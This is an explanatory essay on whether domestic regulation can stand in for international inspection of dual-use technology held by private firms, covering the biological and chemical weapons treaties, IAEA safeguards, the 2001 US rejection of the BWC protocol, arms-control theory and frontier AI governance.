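# Domestic regulation in place of international inspection for dual-use technology developed by private firms

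## What has to be verified when private firms develop dual-use technology

A dual-use technology has legitimate civilian uses and also uses that could cause mass harm. Examples include nuclear fuel, industrial chemicals, research on dangerous microbes and the most capable AI models (frontier AI). Governments have signed treaties to keep nuclear material, chemistry and biology out of weapons programmes, but no comparable treaty exists for AI.

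Treaties bind states, but private firms do most of the work in biotechnology and advanced AI. Only a government with jurisdiction over a firm can license, search, fine or close it. So a state that promises to prevent a dangerous activity is largely promising to control companies, and other states want some way to tell whether it does. One answer is to rely on domestic regulation (each state's own laws, licences, inspections and penalties) instead of international inspectors, but it is disputed whether that is enough.

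### Dual use in biology and in AI

Official definitions of dual use differ, as Harris (2016) shows in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The European Commission and US export rules define it by whether an item has both civil and military uses. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences focused on the user instead, contrasting legitimate work for human benefit with misuse for bioterrorism. Researchers at the University of Maryland used a broader definition that included accidents. A list of controlled items addresses much of the danger if it lies in the item, but if it lies in the user, somebody has to find out who has the item and what they are doing with it.

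Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, is a clear example of dual-use technology in biology. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, note that AI has helped improve gene sequencing and synthesis, which speeds up work on vaccines and gene therapy. Someone could also use those improvements to develop transmissible biological agents, with the same machine and possibly the same order form.

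AI software that chemists use to design molecules and plan how to make them is one example of dual-use technology. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (2026), Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, describes a March 2026 report on this software by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Sofi writes that these tools let researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise than before, and that toxicity-prediction programs have sped up the work further. A drug company uses toxicity predictions to rule out poisonous molecules, but a weapons maker could use the same predictions to choose them.

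Satellites can count missile silos, and a missile in a silo has only one purpose. But whether work with a DNA synthesiser or a trained AI model is lawful depends on who is doing it and why, and the best evidence of both is usually in a private company's records.

### Two questions inside one word

People use "verification" to mean two different things. One is a government checking what its own firms are doing, which is domestic oversight. The other is verification in the strict sense, in which one state or an international body judges whether another state keeps an agreement. When private firms develop the technology, this includes judging whether the other state's government knows what its firms are doing and acts on what it knows.

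A government with excellent inspectors and full files might still be unable to convince a rival, because the files contain trade secrets or because the rival suspects that officials have arranged them for show. Another government might pass every international visit while a small, unregistered firm does something that neither the government nor the visitors know about. Which failure matters more depends on the threat. Domestic oversight provides most of the protection against a reckless company or a terrorist posing as a customer. It may provide none against a secret state weapons programme, since the regulator and the culprit work for the same government.

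Sofi's article shows how easily a firm's internal checks can be confused with international verification. It discusses a job that the AI company Anthropic advertised, for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives, and likens such staff to the verification officers of international bodies. Sofi adds that treaty officers answer to governments, while these employees answer to a board and a chief executive. That difference seems more important than the similarity. A company that tests its own model learns what the model can do, but its government learns the results only if the firm volunteers them or a law requires it to report them. A foreign government has even less direct access.

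### From treaty to firm

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has 189 states parties and reaches private firms through Article IV. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the article requires each state to take whatever national measures it needs to prohibit biological weapons and to prevent anyone from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping them on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not list these measures. Smith and colleagues mention legislation, regulations, codes of conduct and good practices as possible forms, so states have a great deal of choice.

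The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is more specific. Its Article VII, which the OPCW's *Article VII* page reproduces in full, obliges each state to do the following:

- forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the treaty forbids to a state, and back the ban with penal law;
- allow no such activity in any place under its control;
- extend the penal law to its own nationals when they act abroad;
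- give other states legal assistance;
- set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other states;
- inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

All of these duties fall on the state. The OPCW's director-general said in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) that the convention "is not self-executing", so a company that makes a nerve agent commits a crime only if some state has outlawed it. The OPCW says on its website that one reason national measures matter so much is that the treaty covers private chemical enterprises.

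When the OPCW selects a private chemical plant in the United States for a routine inspection, it notifies the US National Authority. That authority and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, then notify the plant. Under BIS's *Part 716*, the federal rule on these visits, the plant has four hours to consent. If it does not, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. A BIS host team escorts the inspectors throughout, and its leader decides whether a request to see a particular building or record is reasonable. Inspectors cannot see technology that falls under US arms-export rules unless the US government authorises its release. Before leaving, they review their preliminary written findings with the host team and the plant's staff.

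No international official gives the company a binding order in this procedure. US law both compels the company and limits what the inspectors see.

One state can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a violation. It is harsher than a routine inspection, but it also goes through the national government. It can target any facility or location, including one that has never had to make a declaration. BIS's *Part 717* provides for as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the US point of entry, and for up to 84 hours of inspection unless the two teams agree on more. If the owner withholds consent, the Department of Justice seeks a criminal warrant with help from BIS. The plant may still hand a sample to the American host team leader, who releases it to the inspectors for analysis.

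Nuclear inspectors also depend on the state to let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their promises about nuclear material and technology. In June, the IAEA (2026) told its board that for almost a year it had had no access to the declared Iranian facilities that military attacks hit in June 2025, and had therefore lost track of the nuclear material previously declared there. War is an extreme reason for losing access, but an inspectorate has no power of its own to restore it.

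No treaty yet requires AI companies to submit to outside review. The OPCW has deep expertise in chemical weapons and would like AI companies to engage with it but, as Sofi points out, it cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for outside review or consult it before a release. A future AI treaty could create that duty, but a government would still have to write it into law before it bound the company.

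### The tools at each link

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools for regulating their own firms. For chemistry, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for lawmakers, covers most of them: prohibitions with penalties, licences for the most dangerous production, compulsory reporting, controls on transfers and a legal basis for letting inspectors in.

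Criminal law is the bluntest of these. The OPCW's 1998 note recommended penalties severe enough to deter, and mentioned that some drafts allowed sentences of up to life imprisonment. It also reported that some states had made it an offence to refuse access to an inspection site or to damage inspectors' seals. But a government can't learn from a criminal statute what is happening in a particular building. It needs registration and reporting to know which firms exist and what they handle, and its own inspectors to compare the reports with the site. Licensing goes further by making an activity illegal until the government has approved it. Export control applies the same principle at the border, to goods, software and knowledge.

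Few of the organisations covered by British chemical weapons controls handle the most dangerous chemicals. Of the CWC's three schedules of chemicals, Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the UK National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. Eleven received licences in 2025 to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals, and only two of those could produce them. In the same year, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of discrete organic chemicals, a very broad class of carbon compounds. Another 253 reported smaller dealings in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, for which Britain sets no minimum quantity. The British government knows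 which organisations reported these smaller dealings, but the OPCW receives only national totals.

States check on one another mainly through declarations, routine visits, challenge inspections and intelligence. Under the CWC, every state must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates. Inspectors then check those declarations through routine visits to a sample of sites. At a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals, for instance, they check that activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. Britain had five routine inspections in 2025, two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down and three at industrial sites. Quantity thresholds also limit which plants can be routinely inspected. In the United States, a Schedule 2 plant becomes open to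 routine inspection only at ten times the amount that triggers a declaration.

Intelligence gathered outside formal verification has produced some of the most important discoveries. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the BWC had failed to detect. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. The Iranian case suggests that tips and inspections work better together, though two cases are too few to show how much each contributes.

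These tools also build on one another. On a routine international visit, inspectors check a declaration that draws on reports national law requires from firms. International inspection in chemistry has therefore always depended on domestic regulation. People disagree about whether domestic regulation is enough without international inspection.

Existing regimes give quite different answers:

| Regime | What the state does at home | What other states can use to check |
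|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (BWC) | Prohibits and prevents under Article IV, by measures of its own choosing | Consultation, confidence-building reports, a request for a UN Security Council investigation; no inspectorate |
| Chemical weapons (CWC) | Passes penal law, runs a National Authority, collects reports from firms | Annual declarations, routine visits, challenge inspections |
| Nuclear safeguards | Accepts a safeguards agreement and gives inspectors access | IAEA inspections, cameras, seals and satellite images; referral to the Security Council |
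| Frontier AI | Has no treaty duty; a few jurisdictions have passed their own laws | No agreed mechanism; public documents and intelligence |

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspection system because negotiations on a protocol that would have added one collapsed in 2001. Its states parties have some support from outside the treaty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, adds legal force to some of the same duties, and the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, maintains common export control lists.

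Nuclear safeguards are the most hands-on of the four. IAEA figures for 2024 show more than 3,000 in-field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, under agreements with 190 states. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported nearly 3,000 verifications, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals that the agency had checked. Seals and cameras suit material that stays in a container, but they would be less useful for a microbe that reproduces or a model that someone can copy. The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. According to Wasil and colleagues, it supplies information to its member states and to the Security Council, which alone can impose UN sanctions or authorise force.

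AI is subject only to domestic regulation, and there is little of it. According to Sofi, California's SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. On Sofi's reading, none of these laws specifically covers the tests companies run to see whether their models could help someone build a weapon.

People who accept all of this fall into four camps. Those who would rely on national law argue that only a government has authority over a private firm, so states should concentrate on licensing, policing and punishing their own companies. Those who favour international inspection reply that a rival has little reason to trust a state's assurances about its own firms until outsiders can inspect them. Supporters of jurisdictional certification would leave firms to national regulators and have an international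 body judge whether each state's regulatory system meets a common standard. Sceptics of both national law and international checks doubt that either will restrain a rival state that has decided the weapon, or the technological lead, is worth having.

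## The case for relying on national law

The United States made the fullest official case for relying on national law in 2001, when it rejected a draft protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Negotiators had worked on the protocol for six and a half years, and their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the US special negotiator for chemical and biological arms control, told them that his government would not support the text and that no amendment could make it acceptable. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), released by International Information Programs, a State Department office, contains his full speech.

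Mahley argued almost entirely against inspection, and Washington did not present its alternative until November. The case against inspection and the case for national law need separate evidence, because even if inspectors were useless in biology, national law might be no better.

### Why inspectors would miss a biological weapons programme

Inspection normally starts from a list of sites. US officials had assessed which American facilities were relevant to the treaty, and Mahley put the number "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands". The number and locations of these sites also changed often and irregularly, so he saw no hope of keeping a complete list accurate. Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had given Congress examples of what such a list would contain, including beer brewers, yogurt makers and many academic laboratories (International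 Information Programs, *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol*, 2001).

Mahley thought the negotiators had made a basic mistake by taking the chemical weapons treaty as their model. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons have commercial uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, these plants need equipment that outsiders can recognise. States can therefore declare all such plants, inspectors can visit them repeatedly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. An undeclared fermenter is not suspicious in the same way, because the owner of almost any sizeable biological facility could divert it to weapons work. Lacey added that a militarily significant chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one takes pounds, and the equipment to make it would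 fit in a small space inside an ordinary building.

Under the protocol, states would have declared certain kinds of site and inspectors would have visited a random sample of them. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 25 visits a year. A declared site then has a 1 in 20 chance of a visit in any year and an undeclared site has none, and a government that wants to hide weapons work can choose which kind to use. Mahley also expected most visits to go to the states least likely to be building weapons, because most biological work took place there.

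The draft allowed challenge investigations of suspected sites. Lacey conceded that these could help deter cheating, but thought a violator would have time to clean up or could explain the evidence away as civilian work.

Mahley said that US officials had considered the most intrusive visits physically possible and had concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. If so, giving inspectors wider powers would not help. He gave no details of that analysis, although much of his case depends on it.

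Mahley also thought the visits would do harm. A drug plant's capacity reveals the size of its market and its likely profit, and an ordinary production line may be cheaper to run than a competitor's because of its layout. The protocol would have let the host restrict what inspectors saw, but he expected hostile states or competitors to exploit such restrictions to make unfounded allegations, which a firm could refute only at some cost and probably after losing business. Drug and biotechnology companies had already said they feared industrial espionage, according to BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001).

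Biodefence (research into protection against biological attack) raised a similar problem. If states had to declare only some of this work, a violator could hide a weapons programme in the rest, but declaring all of it would expose states' defences. Mahley said the United States had the most to lose because it had described a larger biodefence programme than any other participant.

### What Washington offered in its place

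By November the threat looked different. After the attacks of 11 September, someone had sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people. *Statement on Strengthening the International Regime Against Biological Weapons* (Bush 2001), issued on 1 November, listed seven proposals, beginning with strict national criminal laws. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented a fuller version in Geneva on 19 November, at the conference BWC members hold every five years to review the treaty. *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* (Bolton 2001) contains his speech and much of his press briefing.

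Tucker, in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*, counted nine measures in the package. Bolton did not number them, but they can be divided like this:

| Proposal | Who would act | Whom it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Make biological weapons work a crime and ease extradition | National legislatures, police and courts | Individuals and groups |
| Restrict access to dangerous microbes, secure them and report releases | National regulators | Laboratories and firms |
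| Warn scientists about genetic engineering and explore oversight of high-risk experiments | National regulators | Scientists |
| Adopt a professional code of conduct | Governments and scientific bodies | Scientists |
| Enforce strict biosafety procedures | National regulators | Laboratories and firms |
| Strengthen the World Health Organization's disease surveillance | Governments and the WHO | Outbreaks from any source |
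| Offer rapid medical and investigative help | Governments | States suffering an outbreak |
| Settle compliance concerns by mutual consent, including voluntary visits | Governments | States under suspicion |
| Accept UN inspectors after a suspicious outbreak or alleged attack | The UN secretary-general | States under suspicion |

Five of the nine concern people and laboratories under a government's jurisdiction. Two are mainly about public health, although better surveillance might also expose a secret release. Only the last two deal directly with a state that might be breaking its commitments, and one of those depends on that state's consent.

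The last proposal is for international inspection, even though the package was meant to replace it. Bolton wanted to require states to admit inspectors once the secretary-general had decided on an inspection. But the whole package would have gone into the conference's final document, which, as Brugger explained in *U.S. Presents Alternatives to BWC Protocol at Review Conference*, binds states politically but not under international law. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, called it unrealistic to expect states to give up their right to refuse inspections without a treaty. The proposal also left out sites where somebody might be developing or producing weapons but had not yet released anything.

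The two halves of the US case seem to address different threats. Mahley judged the protocol mainly by whether it would expose a government with a secret weapons programme, and by that test visits to Swiss or American drug companies look like a waste. The November package dealt mostly with terrorists, careless laboratories and rogue scientists. If those are the threat, it makes sense to visit the countries with the most biotechnology, and Mahley's complaint about visiting the wrong states is much weaker.

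Governments disputed whether national law was enough, but few objected to the national measures themselves. In *Return to Geneva*, Pearson (2002) reviewed the papers that states submitted to the conference and found that Japan and the European Union had also proposed or supported national criminal laws, controls on pathogens and oversight of genetic engineering. According to Tucker, several of the US measures entered the draft final declaration. The conference broke down on its last day over a US demand to end the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. When it resumed a year later, Tóth proposed a programme of meetings on national legislation and pathogen oversight in 2003, investigations and disease surveillance in 2004 and codes of conduct in 2005. The Arms Control Association noted that these topics drew heavily on the American proposals.

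### Why inspection can reveal too much

Mahley's complaint about secrets has a more general version in political science. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal between one state that could secretly arm and another that wants to be sure it has not. Let τ be the probability that monitoring reveals an attempt to arm in a given period, λ the probability that the attempt succeeds in that period and k its cost. S is the value that the deal saves the two sides together, G is the arming state's gain from success compared with the punishment it would otherwise face, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The state has no reason to cheat secretly if

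δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so for each expected profit from cheating there is a minimum τ that makes the promise believable. This minimum is higher if weapons would come quickly or would greatly change the balance of power.

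There is also a maximum level of openness, above which the inspecting state would do better to use what it had learned to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. This is because inspectors looking for one weapon see other things, such as the weak points of a military base. If a state's own intelligence is not good enough to detect cheating, the two sides can agree on inspections only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing else, some level of inspection would always work, however strong the temptation to cheat.

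Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. The regime obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. They attribute the obstruction to the regime's belief that the United States would use the inspectors' access to help overthrow it.

Coe and Vaynman expect the minimum intrusiveness of an effective inspection to be higher when a capability is small, quick to produce, possible at many sites and similar to civilian work, which is very close to Mahley's description of a biological weapons programme. The maximum a state can safely accept depends on what else is at the site, and here their theory helps Mahley less than it might seem to. They say that inspections pose few security risks in an open country where the relevant sites belong to civilian firms with no role in security. Much of the American biotechnology industry seems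 to fit that description. On their account, the serious security risk comes from inspecting biodefence laboratories, and a vaccine company would worry mainly about its trade secrets.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) brings trade secrets into the theory and classifies technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by physical features, development path, deployment patterns and speed of conversion. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is poor, and whatever they see is likely to reveal something valuable about other weapons or products when integration is high.

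Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in a "dead zone" for arms control when its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and it is highly integrated into the economy and the armed forces. They examined 24 weapons technologies and found five that had been in the zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement they found in the zone was the BWC, which they count in favour of their theory because it has such serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But it is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and states have accepted intrusive inspection of it.

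Vaynman and Volpe's classification of biotechnology is open to argument. They note that chemical and biological weapons both belong to specialised military units with narrow tasks, and that both civilian industries reach into many parts of the economy. Yet they class chemistry as niche, because of its small military role, and modern biotechnology as highly integrated. If they had classed the two alike, either biotechnology would fall outside the dead zone, or the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, would be a success inside it. Mahley's explanation of the difference seems more convincing, and it rests on distinguishability, because chemical plants are recognisable.

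AI does badly on both variables. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them, and switching between these uses may take only new instructions. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. That access would expose what a developer most wants to keep from competitors and, once armed forces rely on similar systems, what a government most wants to keep from rivals. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that international control of AI faces "insurmountable challenges" and suggest restricting what states do with it instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

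The paper's conclusion about AI is a forecast rather than a finding. AI was not among the 24 technologies it studied. The paper left out anything that merely enables or improves weapons, such as electricity, and it describes AI as an enabling technology. It also concerns military competition between states, so a narrower agreement about how private companies train or test their models might be easier to check.

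The theory also does not show that national law works. Poor distinguishability hinders government inspectors as much as foreign ones, since both have trouble guessing the purpose of a fermenter or a trained model by looking at it. High integration is mainly a problem for foreign inspectors, because a firm that opens its files to its own government is not handing them to a rival state. A national regulator can therefore ask for much more, and may learn from orders, staff records and internal messages what it could not learn from the equipment. This is probably the best theoretical argument for relying on national law, but it depends on the regulator asking for those records.

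### What national law is supposed to do better

The clearest advantage of national law is legal compulsion, because a criminal statute applies directly to the scientist who steals a culture or the company that ships it. At a press briefing (U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, *Transcript*, 2001), Bolton argued that similar offences in many countries would also help police forces share information and work together, and that this would probably achieve more than cooperation among diplomats. A European official told Brugger that about half of the BWC's members still had no law making the banned activities a crime.

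The argument that national law saves time is weaker. Bolton preferred national legislation to another seven years of negotiation, and a willing parliament can act faster than 144 states (the BWC's membership at the time) can agree on a text. But a parliament can also do nothing for years. The BWC came into force in 1975, and the United States did not pass its implementing law until 1989, as Issues in Science and Technology pointed out.

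Biological expertise is scarce. Mahley thought that visiting even the limited set of declared sites as regularly as inspectors visit chemical plants would take a larger international organisation, and staff with rarer skills, than any negotiator was willing to contemplate. Governments already employ some people with these skills. In 2001 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention regulated transfers of 36 dangerous pathogens and toxins between American laboratories, and the Department of Agriculture had similar rules for plant and animal diseases.

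National agencies are also in the country all year. They can make registration a condition of doing the work, require firms to report changes, and return the next month if an answer looks odd. That gives them a better chance than any visiting inspection team of keeping track of thousands of changing sites.

Mahley's estimate ranged from thousands to tens of thousands, which suggests that Washington did not have a good list of its own laboratories. At Bolton's briefing, a reporter said there was talk of 30,000 American laboratories that could produce anthrax, and asked what US law had done to prevent the attacks. Bolton answered that criminal law deters some people and punishes others, and that perhaps nothing would deter the rest.

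The American officials cared most about protecting secrets. Bolton said the protocol had three fatal defects: its inspections could expose biodefence work to states seeking biological weapons, it would undermine Western export controls, and it put drug companies' legitimate secrets at risk. National oversight avoids the first and third because the information stays within the country, and it leaves export controls unchanged, but other governments learn less.

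### What the position does not claim

None of these officials presented national law as a full solution. Bush said his proposals were not a complete answer to the misuse of biology. Bolton called them "second best solutions" and said the best would be for governments to keep the promise they had already made.

The position is also compatible with international inspection in other fields. Mahley said the United States strongly supported the chemical weapons treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, both of which rely on inspectors. His argument was about biology, and it applies to another technology only if that technology also has a great many sites, nothing distinctive for inspectors to look for, and valuable secrets everywhere.

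American officials also did not claim that national law would catch a government breaking the ban. Lacey told Congress that national intelligence was essential for detecting violations, and cited the Soviet Union and Iraq as cases in which it had worked. But intelligence agencies can report a programme that does not exist as well as miss one that does, and they were later wrong about Iraq. In November 2001 Bolton called the existence of an Iraqi biological weapons programme "beyond dispute". Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by then, and that US intelligence agencies based their contrary conclusion in 2002 almost entirely on presumption.

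Bolton's main objection to the protocol was that a state willing to violate one agreement would violate another. The same objection applies to a state's promise to pass a law. A government with a secret weapons programme could make biological weapons a crime and set up a strict regulator for private laboratories, but never have the regulator inspect the government's own weapons laboratory.

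## The case for international inspection

Supporters of international inspection argue first that only outsiders can check on a government that never sends its regulator into its own weapons laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives outsiders few means of doing so. In 1986 and 1991 its members agreed to exchange reports on subjects such as vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the agreement was not legally binding. Between 1987 and 1995 only 70 of the 139 members sent in any reports, and only 11 took part in every round, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

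In 1992 and 1993 a panel of government experts called VEREX studied whether monitoring the treaty was technically feasible. It concluded that declarations and on-site inspections together could increase confidence that states were complying and could deter cheating. The negotiations that followed produced the draft protocol that the United States rejected in July 2001.

### How the 2001 protocol would have worked

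The draft combined four mechanisms:

- States would have had to declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites and activities that someone could most easily divert to weapons.
- If a declaration raised questions, other states could have asked for clarification through a consultation procedure, which might have led to a visit.
- Inspectors would have made "transparency visits" to a random selection of declared sites, to check that the declarations were accurate.
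- If a state suspected a violation, inspectors could have investigated the site at short notice, whether or not anyone had declared it. They could also have investigated an alleged attack in the field.

If a state declared a vaccine plant and another government noticed that its fermenters could make far more vaccine than the company sold, that government could ask for an explanation and, if the answer was poor, seek a visit. The plant might also be chosen in the random draw, and inspectors would then compare the building with the declaration. If the other government had intelligence that somebody was growing anthrax in the plant, or in an undeclared warehouse nearby, it could ask for an investigation.

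A state can accept a random visit without embarrassment because the visit does not imply wrongdoing. Governments may hesitate to request an investigation because it amounts to an accusation, especially if they would have to reveal how they got their information.

Most of the negotiators wanted this system. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) records that in the two days before Mahley rejected the chairman's text, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed it as the basis for adopting a protocol that year. After the US withdrew, the other states considered continuing without it but soon dropped the idea.

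### Why a visit can help without finding a weapon

The protocol's supporters replied to Mahley that a visit can be useful even if inspectors find nothing, an argument they credit to Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official. A government that wants biological weapons would find it convenient to make them in a working vaccine plant, which already has the equipment, the trained staff and an innocent reason for both. If inspectors might turn up there, the government has to consider a secret site instead. Buying equipment without a plausible customer, moving specialists out of their normal jobs and keeping them quiet would each give foreign intelligence agencies something to notice.

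In the earlier example of a made-up country with 500 declared sites and 25 random visits a year, a declared plant has a 5% chance of a visit in any one year and about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one visit over ten years. If inspectors noticed something wrong on only one in five visits to a guilty plant, the chance of exposing it over the decade would be about 10%. As Mahley said, this is a poor way to catch violators. But a government choosing where to put a ten-year programme might well avoid a declared plant because of the 40% chance that foreign inspectors would visit.

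In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, this effect works mainly through k, the cost of trying to arm. Random visits to declared plants make cheating there riskier. A violator who uses a secret site instead must spend more, and so has less to gain from cheating. The visits do not directly raise the chance of detecting the secret site.

MacEachin's argument depends on secret sites being harder to run. If a militarily significant arsenal needs as little space as Lacey told Congress, the added difficulty may be modest. Visits to vaccine plants would also do little to hinder a state that had always planned to use a military laboratory. The argument is probably strongest for a country with few specialists and few fermenters, where the same people and machines would have to do both civilian and weapons work.

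A duty to declare also makes some evidence easier to interpret. A satellite picture of an unfamiliar fermentation plant doesn't prove a violation on its own. But if the state was required to declare plants of that kind and didn't declare this one, the omission is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the plant was for. This helps only with the kinds of site on the declaration list, which would have left out most of Mahley's "tens of thousands" of sites.

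### Where national laws fall short

Tucker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology before the suspended 2001 conference resumed, accepted that the American proposals for national laws had some value against terrorists, but objected that such laws cannot set a uniform standard. Terrorists could work wherever the law was weakest, and some states would never pass a law or would fail to enforce it. Controls on pathogens had the same weakness. Hundreds of laboratories and companies around the world handled dangerous microbes under differing rules, so tighter American rules would do little to reduce the global risk.

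This is a strong objection to letting each state write its own rules, but a weaker argument for inspectors. Tucker proposed two treaties about national law as remedies. One, which the Harvard Sussex Program (a non-governmental research group) had already drafted, would make it a crime for individuals to possess or use biological weapons. The other, a "Biosecurity Convention", would set uniform limits on access to pathogens. Somebody would still have to check whether states were applying the common rules, but they might do that by examining laws and regulators, without visiting vaccine plants.

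Tucker did want inspectors for states that break the ban themselves. Since 1987 the UN secretary-general has had the authority to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack without waiting for a vote. In 1992 UN teams investigated alleged chemical attacks in Mozambique and Azerbaijan and concluded that both allegations were false. Disproving an allegation is also useful, since the accused may have no other convincing way to clear themselves. But in the early 1980s governments accused of chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan kept UN experts away from the sites, and those investigations were inconclusive.

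Tucker wanted a treaty that obliged states to admit investigators, so that a refusal might lead to economic sanctions. He also wanted the treaty to cover suspected development and production, which the American proposal left out.

If inspections are a legal duty, refusing one is a breach, and other governments can respond to it even if they never learn what was in the building. If visits are voluntary, a state is within its rights to refuse and can cite trade secrets or national pride. A legal duty still does not guarantee access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has found in Iran.

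### How well the American objections hold up

Pearson and colleagues, three British academics, examined Mahley's speech section by section. They concluded that its arguments were illogical and invalid, and that several of them concerned problems that were not in the protocol's text. This seems too sweeping as a verdict on all the American objections.

Part of the case for inspection concerns American conduct. President Clinton told the UN in 1996 that the work should be complete by 1998, and six days before Mahley's speech the G8 foreign ministers welcomed efforts to strengthen the BWC. Of more than 450 working papers in the negotiations, the United States submitted about 16, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The American papers included proposed wording for investigations, for visits to clarify declarations and for reports on biodefence, and the last was dated February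 2001. If the United States thought the whole approach was mistaken, it had years to say so in writing. However, a new president had taken office that January, and a late objection can still be sound.

Mahley was probably right about whether random visits could catch violators. He was less clearly right about investigations, which could have followed up intelligence about a particular building. He also described the negotiators' task as strengthening confidence in compliance, which a measure can do without catching every violator. But that confidence needs good grounds, and US officials warned that the protocol would create a false sense of security. This would happen if governments took an uneventful visit as proof of innocence. States with good intelligence agencies seem unlikely to make that mistake, but smaller states, which would depend more on the inspectors' reports, might. Since the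 protocol never came into force, there is no record to settle the point.

Claims about the burden on industry look exaggerated. In the hypothetical country, a declared plant would get a random visit about once in twenty years, and American chemical plants already host international inspectors under rules that let a government team limit what they see. Concern about trade secrets is more reasonable, because a firm can lose one in a single visit. Other delegations thought the draft struck a fair balance between access and confidentiality. The trade-off is unavoidable, though, because a visit becomes less useful as the host is allowed to hide more.

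The biodefence objection was the strongest. An enemy could use a list of the diseases a country can defend against to work out which ones it can't. But the United States had itself proposed detailed wording for biodefence declarations in 1998 and 1999, according to the inventory of working papers in Pearson and colleagues. This weakens the objection a little, because the United States evidently thought at the time that it could safely disclose something.

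American officials also feared that their export controls would be weakened, and later events partly support them. In August 2026 BWC members were still arguing over whether importing countries should be able to challenge a refused export licence. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the treaty's meetings, called this cluster of issues probably the most challenging of all.

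Pearson and colleagues' best point is that the United States did not have to choose between national law and the protocol. They describe a "web of deterrence" made up of a strong ban, controls on pathogens, protection against attack and a determined response to any use or threat of use. They consider each of these insufficient alone, and argue that the protocol would have strengthened national controls on pathogens as well as the ban. Few governments objected to the American proposals for national law, so the United States could probably have had both those laws and the protocol. This answers the claim that national law is a substitute for inspection, but whether visits would deter enough cheating to justify the risk to biodefence secrets remains a matter of judgement.

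### The working group and the American AI proposal

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on their agenda in December 2022, when their review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the group's mandate, which covers seven topics, including verification, national implementation and scientific cooperation. The group could consider "possible legally-binding measures" but had to decide everything by consensus. It had 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026.

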